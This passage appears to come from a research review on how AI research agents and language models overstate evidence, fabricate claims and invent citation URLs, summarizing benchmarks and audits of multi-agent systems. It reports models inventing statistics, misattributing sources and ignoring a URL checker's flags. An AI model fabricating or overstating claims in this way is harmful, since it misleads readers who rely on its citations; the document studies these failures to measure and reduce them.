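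A strict quotation rule can reject correct claims that a careful reader could work out from the page, because no sentence states them directly. Yeginbergen and colleagues removed about 350 examples from a set of general-knowledge questions because the documents contained only background. Even then, when the system enforced the format, it used up its retries on about 40% of the questions and declined to answer. The researchers suspect that many of the remaining documents also didn't state the answer explicitly.

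### How far the clinical results can be trusted

The 37.1% figure depends partly on the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek rated 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims as fully supported, while GPT-5 mini rated 38.9% that way and Grok 4.3 rated 29.6%. For GPT-5.4's claims, the judges' figures were 76.9%, 76.3% and 64.1%, in the same order. Changing the judge shifts these rates by up to 13 points, but the gap between the two models remains large.

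Two of the study's authors also labeled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the main judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the pairs and the other on 89%. Whenever either disagreed with the judge, they rated the claim as better supported. Of the 30 claims that the judge called partly supported, one annotator considered four fully supported and the other five. The true rates of full support may therefore be several points higher than the main judge's verdicts indicate.

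A more serious limit is that each question came from a guideline subsection that contained the answer, and the retrieval step usually found that subsection. Zhang and colleagues describe this as close to a best case. Fabrication seems more likely when a model lacks evidence it needs, as gpt-5.2 did in *Paper Pilot*. A low rate of possible fabrication on answerable questions can't show what Claude Opus 5 would do when the evidence is missing.

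The clinical study also has no condition in which the models answered without quoting, so it can't show whether requiring quotations changed what they claimed. Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Show Your Work*. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial accepted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease or both. The models gave only a label in one condition and added an exact supporting quotation in the other. They could decline to answer in either condition.

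When required to quote, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on the abstracts they classified, and Claude Opus 4.5 was less accurate. All three classified slightly fewer abstracts. Between 83% and 91% of runs produced a valid quotation, but a judge model found that only 48% to 79% of those quotations supported the label. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the labels with supporting quotations, accuracy rose and coverage fell. In this task, the quotations were more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for improving the answers.

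## Why are claims overstated when the evidence beside them is accurate?

A quotation can match its source exactly and concern the right subject but still be too weak to support the claim beside it. This was uncommon in the clinical study. Of the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that lacked full support, 54 overstated their quotations. Overstatement seems to be more common when a model summarizes a study, or draws a conclusion from several, than when it repeats a guideline's recommendations.

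### Five ways to overstate

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* distinguishes five ways a claim can be stronger than its source. The table gives an example of each from the paper's benchmark, ForceBench.

| Dimension | What the source supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child. | Taking it results in up to a 40% risk. |
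| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–62. | Men were more susceptible. |
| Scope | In children with convulsive status epilepticus (a prolonged seizure), levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin. | In patients with status epilepticus, levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin. |
| Time | As of 2019, Atlantic City had nine casinos. | Atlantic City currently has nine casinos. |
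| Number | Ebola's R0, the average number of people one case infects, is typically 1.5 to 2.0. | Ebola's R0 is 2.0. |

Each overstated claim keeps the subject and most of the words of the accurate one, so a reader who glances at the source may not notice the difference. The Ebola claim even uses a number from the source. A claim can also be overstated in more than one way. "Night work causes high blood pressure" turns the association in the nurse study into a cause and extends it from nurses to everyone. ForceBench excludes such claims, as well as claims that combine several sources, which are common in research reports.

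### Can a model notice the difference?

The researchers built ForceBench by drafting pairs of claims about passages from existing collections of cited answers. Two annotators reviewed each of 433 candidates, and 283 passed. The final test used 198 pairs, spread almost evenly across the five dimensions.

Four judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash) saw each passage with one claim at a time. Under an ordinary prompt, which asked whether the passage supported the claim, "fully supported" scored 1, "partially supported" scored 0.5 and anything else scored 0. The main measure is the violation rate:

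> violation rate = pairs in which the overstated claim scores at least as high as the warranted claim ÷ all pairs

A judge passes if it calls the Ebola range fully supported and the single figure partially supported. It fails if it gives both claims the same label, even if it rejects both. An unreadable answer or a refusal also counts as a failure, so the violation rate is higher than the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the overstated claim.

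Under the ordinary prompt, the judges failed to prefer the warranted claim in 47.2% of cases (374 of 792). When they were asked whether the passage justified the full strength of the claim, the rate fell to 24.5%, whether or not the prompt named the five dimensions. With an irrelevant rubric on things like clarity and the authority of the source, the rate was 50.9%. The improvement therefore came from asking about strength, not just from giving more detailed instructions.

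Scoring each claim by the number of words it shared with the passage gave a violation rate of 32.8%, lower than the judges' rate under the ordinary prompt. This is probably because a word count rarely gives two claims exactly the same score, whereas a judge with a few labels often does. A program with hand-written rules, which deducted points for changes such as "may" to "will" or a range to a single figure, had a rate of 23.2%. But its rules covered the same dimensions as the test, and it still failed on 43.6% of the pairs about time.

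These figures measure how well models detect overstatement. They do not measure how often models overstate, because the researchers chose passages whose wording was easy to inflate and wrote the overstated claims themselves. They suggest that a study that only asks a judge whether a source supports a claim will miss many overstatements.

### How often do models overstate?

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured overstatement in ordinary cited answers. They gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, covering subjects such as law, medicine and programming. They then retrieved the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini compare each page with the sentences that cited it. The table shows the results for 761,495 citations.

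| Level | Relation between claim and page | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5: Supported | The page contains the claim and agrees with it. | 61.2% |
| 4: Amplified | The page makes the claim with less certainty or a narrower scope. | 7.1% |
| 3: Contradicted | The page argues the opposite. | 1.1% |
| 2: Misattributed | The page has related content, but in a different context. | 6.1% |
| 1: Fabricated | The page does not contain the claim. | 24.5% |

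Overstated claims belong at level 4 and make up 7.1% of all citations. They are about one in ten of the citations at the top two levels, where the cited page makes some version of the claim. One passage in the paper puts claims stated without the source's hedges at level 3, but the judge's instructions put them at level 4. Counting all of level 3 as overstatement would add only about one percentage point.

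Seo and colleagues also report a failure rate for each model, which covers only levels 1 and 2 and so excludes overstated claims. The rate was 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18.0% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, 30.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 33.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 34.1% for Perplexity's Sonar. The four models from xAI and OpenAI ranged from 40.5% to 44.9%.

Not all of these failures are fabrications in the usual sense, since a model may have taken a claim from one page and cited another. The comparison between companies is also uncertain, because the researchers checked the two sentences before each citation for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, while Anthropic and Google supplied blocks of text linked to their citations. If a citation was meant to cover only one of the two sentences, the other could have made it look like a failure.

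The 7.1% figure may be low because the judge was told to choose "supported" when a difference was minor. Many answers on Stack Exchange subjects are also plain facts or instructions, which are harder to overstate than a study's findings.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found much higher rates in research summaries. They compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles, checking whether each summary turned a result about particular participants into a statement about a whole category of people, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

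In one example, a trial found that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of these broader conclusions. Twenty of the original abstracts already contained one, so only the excess over 20% comes from the models.

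| Model | Asked for a summary | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broader conclusion (the chance that a summary contained one divided by the chance that it did not) were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

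Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025. Some of the changes they counted are harmless. For example, a trial found that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and a summary changed this to "does not". The new wording is broader, but many readers would consider it fair. Peters and Chin-Yee compared only the wording and did not judge whether each study's evidence justified the broader conclusion.

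*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) tested newer systems on full research reports. It uses "smoothing" for conclusions that have some support but are stronger than the evidence as a whole justifies. For instance, one report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than an approach based on Stable Diffusion, an established image generator. The report cited a paper in which people preferred a token-based model's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model. But in a table in the same paper, the token-based model scored lower on an automatic test.

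For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched all the documents the report cited for supporting evidence, while a second looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. The system then grouped this evidence by topic, and a judge model scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Scores of 3 or more count as material overstatement, and scores of 4 or 5 as severe. The table shows the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of four question sets.

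| System | Conclusions | Material or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 430 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 443 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 445 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 404 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 435 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 408 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 434 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

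These rates are far above the 7.1% in *Verified Misguidance*, partly because they cover only conclusions, not every cited sentence. The standard is also stricter, since a conclusion can be faithful to the document cited beside it and still score badly because another document in the report gives evidence against it.

The number of documents cited doesn't easily explain the differences in scores between systems. Gemini, which had the worst scores, cited two to five times as many documents as Luna or Sol, and more documents could give an agent looking for counterevidence more to find. But among reports by the same system, the number of documents had almost no correlation with the score (0.03). The overall level of the scores may still partly reflect the agent's instructions, since an agent told to look for counterevidence may find some in most reports.

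### Scoring exaggeration in human papers

Human researchers overstate their results too. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RIGOURATE*, using 872 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They compared 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions with the text, tables and figures in the rest of each paper. A panel of eight models selected the evidence, identifying sentences by number.

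The models then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then with each peer reviewer's comments. In the data used for testing, the final score was the average of these scores. The comments raised scores slightly, by 0.028 on average. Two human evaluators each rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the models was moderate to good (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

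James and colleagues tested whether wording affects the score by writing several versions of a claim while keeping the evidence fixed. The evidence came from experiments in which a model's numerical representations of sentences moved toward a central point during training. A version that claimed to "formally prove" that the representations converge there scored 0.85, because experiments are not a proof. A version that began "our observations suggest" and called the movement one of several processes scored 0.1.

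Across the whole collection, claims with higher scores used words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly" more often, and words such as "show" and "demonstrate" slightly less often. A checker that looked only for strong verbs of proof would therefore miss much of the exaggeration.

The RIGOURATE score can't be compared directly with the percentages for AI reports because it measures the degree of overstatement, and it can also rise when a paper has too few experiments or omits details of its methods. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison with expert summaries is better evidence that models overstate more than people do, although it covers only one kind of expert writing.

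### Exact quotations that mislead

Copying the source doesn't always prevent overstatement, because the words that limit a sentence may be somewhere else. Suppose the page about nurses contained these two sentences:

> One possibility is that the condition is a direct result of working at night. We found no evidence for this.

An agent could quote "the condition is a direct result of working at night" and pass a check for a verbatim match. Even the whole first sentence would mislead a reader who did not see the second. A reader also can't tell from the quotation alone what "the condition" refers to. In the clinical study, the quotation about aspirin similarly left out which patients the advice was for.

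*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2023) documented this problem in systems that summarize a text only by selecting parts of it. Human annotators examined 1,600 summaries from 16 such systems and found at least one problem in 30% of the summaries. In some, a pronoun appeared to refer to the wrong person, and others separated a sentence from one it depended on. The systems are old, but a modern agent that extracts quotations can make the same errors.

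Showing the judge the surrounding paragraph would solve the problem in the nurse example, but not in the report about image generators. Even if an agent had quoted everything the paper said about people's preferences, the quotation would have misled readers because the contrary result was in a table elsewhere. To find that result, an agent would have to search for evidence against the claim, as Singha Roy and colleagues had their second agent do.

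### Which explanations have experimental support?

Models may overstate claims partly because they drop qualifiers like "may" and "in children", which seem expendable, when they shorten a text. This fits the most common change Peters and Chin-Yee found, in which a result about a specified group or number of people became a general statement. But the experts shortened the same articles without significantly broadening the conclusions, so a text can be shortened without overstatement. The explanation also fits QUEST poorly, because its reports drew on some of the smallest collections of documents in the smoothing study but still contained many overstated conclusions. Models even overstate when they don't need to shorten anything, as they did when asked to polish a paragraph in the preliminary tests for *Paper Pilot*.

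Peters and Chin-Yee found that temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, had a large effect on overstatement. The odds of a broader conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks the most probable token, than at 0.7. The narrower wording may often have been the most probable, with random choices leading the model away from it. This is experimental support for one cause of overstatement, but not for any of the usual explanations.

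Models may also overstate because of human writing, either by picking up the habit in training or by accurately repeating an overstatement in the text they have just read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Thelwall had the open model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly 14,149 articles stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the discussion was the most cautious of the three. An agent that can read only the abstract, perhaps because of a paywall, may therefore never see the more cautious version.

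Thelwall relied on one model's ratings of one publisher's journals and did not test whether summaries based on abstracts are more confident. Overstated abstracts also can't explain the results of Peters and Chin-Yee, who used the abstracts as the baseline and found that many models went beyond them.

The evidence that models learn to overstate from their training data is weaker. RIGOURATE shows that research papers contain exaggerated claims from which a model could learn, but James and colleagues did not test whether training on more exaggerated papers makes a model overstate more. The Claude models also overstated much less than the others in the 2025 study. All the models probably learned from broadly similar human writing, so something else probably explains most of that difference.

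Readers' preferences could be part of the reason. Developers often train models on human ratings, and people may rate confident answers higher than hedged ones. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier work in which this kind of training made models overconfident or less able to hedge. They also note that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models they tested. That is weak evidence, because ChatGPT-4.5 differed from those models in many other ways. A proper test would train one copy of a model on ratings that favor confidence and another on ratings that favor caution, then compare their summaries.

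The wording of the request has better experimental support as an explanation. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broader conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. In ForceBench, asking judges about the strength of a claim roughly halved their failures. Models may recognize many overstatements but not treat them as inaccuracies unless the prompt mentions strength. The first experiment involved writing and the second judging, so testing this explanation would require using the ForceBench wording in a request for a summary.

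Models may also overstate because they merge several sources into one sentence and lose the differences between them. Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, with a correlation of 0.37 that narrowly missed statistical significance. But reports by the same system didn't show this pattern, so it may reflect other differences between the systems. Models can also overstate without merging sources, as they did in the 2025 study when they overgeneralized from single abstracts.

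Incomplete reading may also contribute. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues report that engaging with the full documents can reduce smoothing. Yet Luna was one of the two systems that overstated least, so how much each system read can't explain most of the differences in overstatement across systems.

This evidence doesn't show whether combining documents makes overstatement worse, because the number of documents a report cites is a poor guide to how many the model combined in a given sentence. To test this directly, researchers could give the same model the nurse study alone, then together with the study that found no difference among bus drivers, and compare how strongly it stated its conclusion each time.

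## At which step of a research agent's work is support lost?

When several agents handle the evidence, any of them could have introduced an unsupported sentence in the report. A searcher may have summarized a page wrongly, or the writer may have misread an accurate note. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues tried to trace such errors to their source by auditing three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. The notes passed between agents contained many errors, but most of the faults in AI-Q's reports arose at the last step, when the orchestrator wrote them.

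The three systems divide the work in similar ways. Searchers fetch pages and pass on summaries or snippets (short excerpts). Researchers turn these into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report before the orchestrator edits it.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Because the method judges each agent only against its own inputs, an agent that faithfully repeats another's mistake passes.

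A judge model, GPT-5 mini, copies the passages in the inputs that support the sentence, and code checks that the copies are exact. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If they do, the judge sets aside any passage without a citation and checks whether the rest still fully support the sentence. It then keeps only passages whose citations all appear in the sentence, and checks again.

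Suppose a researcher's note gives the 18% figure for nurses, citing [1], and says that a study of bus drivers found no difference, citing [2]. The note also says, without a citation, that poor sleep may explain the result for nurses. The orchestrator could then make four kinds of error.

| Error | What went wrong | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The note doesn't fully support the sentence. | Nurses on night shifts were 40% more likely to report high blood pressure [1]. |
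| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on an uncited part of the note. | Poor sleep may explain the result for nurses [1]. |
| Uncited output | The note has a citation, but the sentence has none. | Nurses on night shifts were 18% more likely to report high blood pressure. |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence omits a citation it needs. | Night work was linked to high blood pressure in nurses but not in bus drivers [1]. |

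"Hallucination" here covers more than fabrication. It includes claims that the inputs only partly support, such as overstatements, and can even include true statements about the source if they are missing from the inputs. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of food safety and added points missing from its inputs. Some of those points appear on the cited page, so the model may have learned about the study in training.

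Human annotators labeled 50 of AI-Q's sentences, and the method gave the same label 76% of the time. The method is accurate enough to detect large differences between agents but not small ones.

### One page or several

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table shows the share of sampled sentences with an error.

| System | Agent | Model | Text it works from | Errors |
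|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher (snippets) | Tavily search service | One page | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | Tavily search service | Up to three pages | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | Search results | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | Notes and plans | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summaries) | GPT-5 nano | One page | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | Summaries and excerpts | 46.6% |
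| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | Notes | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | Draft and analyses | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summaries) | gpt-oss-20b | One page | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | Search results and pages | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | Notes and summaries | 92.5% |

In AI-Q, 3.8% of snippets copied from one page had an error, compared with 70.8% of sentences in the researcher's notes, which combined several pages. But the two figures come from different tests. A snippet automatically carries its page's address and can fail only by losing necessary context, while a note can fail in all four ways. The gap remains large even without the citation errors, because hallucinations made up 79% of the errors in the notes. That means about 56% of the notes' sentences contained something the researcher's inputs didn't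 fully support.

Different models also produced the snippets and the notes, but a weaker model doesn't explain the pattern in the other systems. MS-Agent used its weakest model, GPT-5 nano, to summarize single pages, and almost none of the sentences in those summaries had errors. GPT-5 mini, which combined the results, did far worse. TrajectoryKit used the same model throughout, and its error rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for researchers' notes. Combining sources seems to be much harder for these models than condensing one.

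### Tracing a faulty sentence back

Many sentences in the notes never reach the report, so the error rates for individual agents don't show where the report's faults begin. To trace those faults, Hirsch and colleagues started with each sentence in the report that needed a citation but wasn't fully supported by one, and tested it against the orchestrator's inputs. If the orchestrator had made no error, they followed the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeated the test there. They stopped when they found an error or reached a source page.

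In one example, a summary from AI-Q's search service included the claim that a US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages contained that commitment. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the pages' addresses. The orchestrator then included it in the report, with citations to real articles.

In another case, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator shortened this to a general remark about scheduling, which made the invention harder to notice. Asking the orchestrator to quote its evidence first would probably have prevented neither error, because it could have quoted the notes.

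Such chains were in the minority. The table shows where the errors in the final reports began.

| System | Citation recall | Where errors began | Hallucinations as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

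Most of AI-Q's other errors were citation faults. In nearly half of its orchestrator's errors, the orchestrator had evidence that came with citations but left them out of the report. MS-Agent's orchestrator sometimes cited a note's internal label, which readers can't interpret. These faults prevent readers from checking a claim but don't make it false.

TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that did not contain them. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that its small model caused this, but they did not test the system with other models. TrajectoryKit also scored about as well as MS-Agent for report quality, so a quality score can miss a lot of fabrication.

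The tracing method probably assigns too much blame to the orchestrator, because it works backward and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a number and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. The 84.7% is therefore the share of faulty sentences in which the orchestrator made a mistake, whether or not an earlier agent also made one.

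Zhan and colleagues found that early errors often seemed to lead to later ones. They audited six research agents, five of them proprietary, on 100 questions chosen to provoke errors. Depending on the agent, the agents fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims and misattributed 7% to 21%. The researchers then linked each error to later ones that seemed to rest on it. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run.

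An early error has more later steps to affect, so some of this imbalance is expected. The results are also compatible with those for AI-Q, since an agent can go wrong early and still lose citations when it writes the report. However, less than 2% of planned steps were based on earlier hallucinations in each of the five agents whose plans were visible.

### Taking away the notes

Hirsch and colleagues used 50 questions to test the two changes to AI-Q described earlier: snippets in place of notes, and the instruction about citations. The table gives the full results with standard errors.

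| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Chance could account for the gains in recall, because the standard error of each difference would be five to six points if the runs were independent. All three versions answered the same questions, which may make the true uncertainty smaller, but the published figures don't include a question-by-question comparison. The 6.5-point gain in precision from using snippets is more convincing because it is nearly twice its standard error.

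AI-Q's researchers normally attach the same snippets to the end of their notes. Replacing the notes with the snippets therefore gave the orchestrator no new evidence and only removed the researchers' version of it. If the gain is real, the notes had been misleading the orchestrator even with the source text beside them.

Evidence lost between steps therefore causes some unsupported claims, but it is probably not the main cause in AI-Q. About 30% of the orchestrator's claims still lacked full support when it worked only from snippets. Some of the missing details may have been on the source pages but outside the snippets. Hirsch and colleagues did not trace the remaining errors in this version, so it is unclear how many were inventions and how many were missing citations.

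After the instruction was given, the share of the orchestrator's errors in which it cited nothing fell from 48% to 13%, but the share involving any citation fault fell only from 70% to 60%. Other citation faults must therefore have grown from 22% to 47% of its errors. The orchestrator seems to have started adding citations, but not always the right ones.

Hallucinations rose from 30% to 40% of the orchestrator's errors, mainly because there were fewer errors overall. Combining these shares with the recall figures suggests that the orchestrator hallucinated about nine claims in 100 both before and after the instruction. The estimate is rough because the original tracing covered only 20 questions. It suggests that the instruction improved how the model labeled its evidence but did little to stop it from inventing claims.

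### Summaries of summaries

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss between agents under tighter control. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In the basic version, eight agents took one turn each at a game, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The designers could state all the rules of any game within that limit, so the limit alone did not prevent a complete note.

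Other versions changed one condition at a time. The table shows the average scores of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol over the last four turns, on the ten games where the chain of notes lost the most.

| What the player had | What the writer of the note could read | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A short note | The previous note and the latest turn | 1.65 |
| A short note | The full record of every turn so far | 3.47 |
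| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every turn | No note | 4.24 |

The difference between the last and first rows is the total loss, which splits into three parts:

> total loss = loss from changing agents + loss from summarizing once + loss from summarizing summaries
>
> 2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Replacing one agent with another caused no loss of support as long as the new agent received the full record. Summarizing earlier summaries accounted for 70% of the loss. The share was 82% with the stronger gpt-6-astra but only 40% with the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, which also had trouble summarizing the full record. Telling gpt-6.1-sol to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, recovered little of the loss.

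Across all the games, gpt-6.1-sol recorded about half of the rules correctly in its later notes, recorded 6% incorrectly and left out the rest. But once a false rule had entered a note, the model repeated it in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% of the time.

These agents had to work out the rules, whereas a research agent can often copy a finding from a page, so the size of the loss may not carry over to research reports. The experiment also doesn't show what a writer does about a gap in its notes. The writer could leave the point out, which would reduce coverage, or fill the gap from memory, which could produce a fabrication.

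### Keeping the source text in front of the writer

A research system can avoid some hand-offs by having one model both search and write. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to do this. Search results enter its context as snippets with identifiers, and it marks each claim in its answer with the identifier of the supporting snippet. Another model still summarizes long web pages, but on scientific questions DR Tulu mostly used a search tool that returns paragraphs from papers.

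The table shows citation scores on 100 scientific questions. All four versions used the same search tools.

| Version | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| Trained on example runs, mostly from GPT-5 | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| Also trained by reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 without this training | 42.5% | 33.7% |

Having the snippets in context was not enough, because the untrained models had them too. General capability was not enough either, since the much larger GPT-5 did worse than the untrained Qwen3-8B. The reinforcement learning rewarded good answers and, for part of the training, accurate citations. Shao and colleagues found that turning off the citation reward partway through made little difference to overall scores, but both versions had already trained with it for 650 steps. They did not compare their design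 with one that passes notes to a separate writer, so how much the snippets contributed is unknown.

*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) also uses two agents, a planner and a writer, but changes what passes between them. As the planner searches, a model extracts quotations and data from each page and stores them under identifiers. The planner lists the relevant identifiers beside each section of its outline. The writer retrieves only the evidence for the section it is writing, and the system removes that evidence from the context before the next section.

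With Claude Sonnet 4, this method had a citation accuracy (similar to citation precision) of 93.4%, compared with 86.7% when the writer had all the stored evidence in its context. Both versions used extracted evidence, so the comparison doesn't measure what the extraction lost. But it suggests that a writer can lose track of evidence that is still in its context, which would also help explain why AI-Q's orchestrator did better without the notes.

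The choice of model made a much larger difference. The same design scored 25.0% with Qwen3-30B, 66.1% with gpt-oss-120b and 78.3% with Qwen3-235B. Because gpt-oss-120b extracted the evidence in every case, the differences must come from planning and writing. The audit of AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit did not compare models within one design, but these results support the suspicion that TrajectoryKit's small model caused many of its fabrications.

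However, a small model can learn to cite much more accurately. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 6,000 examples of successful planning and writing, and its citation accuracy rose from 25.0% to 85.9%, higher than that of the 235-billion-parameter model without this training.

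## What do separate verification passes catch and miss?

The methods described so far are meant to keep errors out of a draft, while a verification pass looks for them afterwards. Developers use "verification" for several very different checks, and a false sentence can pass one and fail another. The table shows what each check can establish, with the study of night-shift nurses as the example.

| Check | What it compares | What a pass establishes | An error that passes |
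|---|---|---|---|
| Code looks up the source | The citation with the web or a catalogue | The source exists. | A real page about nurses, cited for a 40% figure it doesn't contain |
| A model reads the claim beside the passage | The claim with the cited text | The passage seems to support the claim. | A false figure that the page itself gives |
| A model reconsiders its own draft | The draft with what the model remembers | The model still gives the same answer. | "Night shifts cause high blood pressure", if the model learned this in training |

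### Looking up the source

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. Their code requested each page and, if it didn't load, searched for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy meant that the page had once existed, so the address counted as invented only if the search found none.

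| System | Addresses | Did not load | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
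| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the other systems. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the simpler systems. The combined rate therefore reflects Gemini's agent more than research agents in general.

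The gap between the last two columns is a clue to where the addresses came from. A system that searches will sometimes cite a page that has since disappeared, because search indexes go out of date. But none of the failed addresses from the four GPT models in the table had an archived copy, which suggests that the models wrote those addresses without retrieving them. The evidence is limited because each model had only about 18 to 35 failures, and a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

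Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models a tool that ran a similar check, and let them correct their citations over several rounds. On 435 expert-written questions, the share of cited URLs that didn't load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The true rates after correction are probably higher by roughly one or two percentage points for each model. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it or required payment, and when the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. The models also seem to have cited less when they had the tool. GPT-5.1 proposed only 11 addresses per question with it, compared with about 46 in a larger run without it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing fewer and safer sources.

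Access to a checker didn't help the much smaller gpt-5-nano, which called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained. Code could have deleted them without another call to the model.

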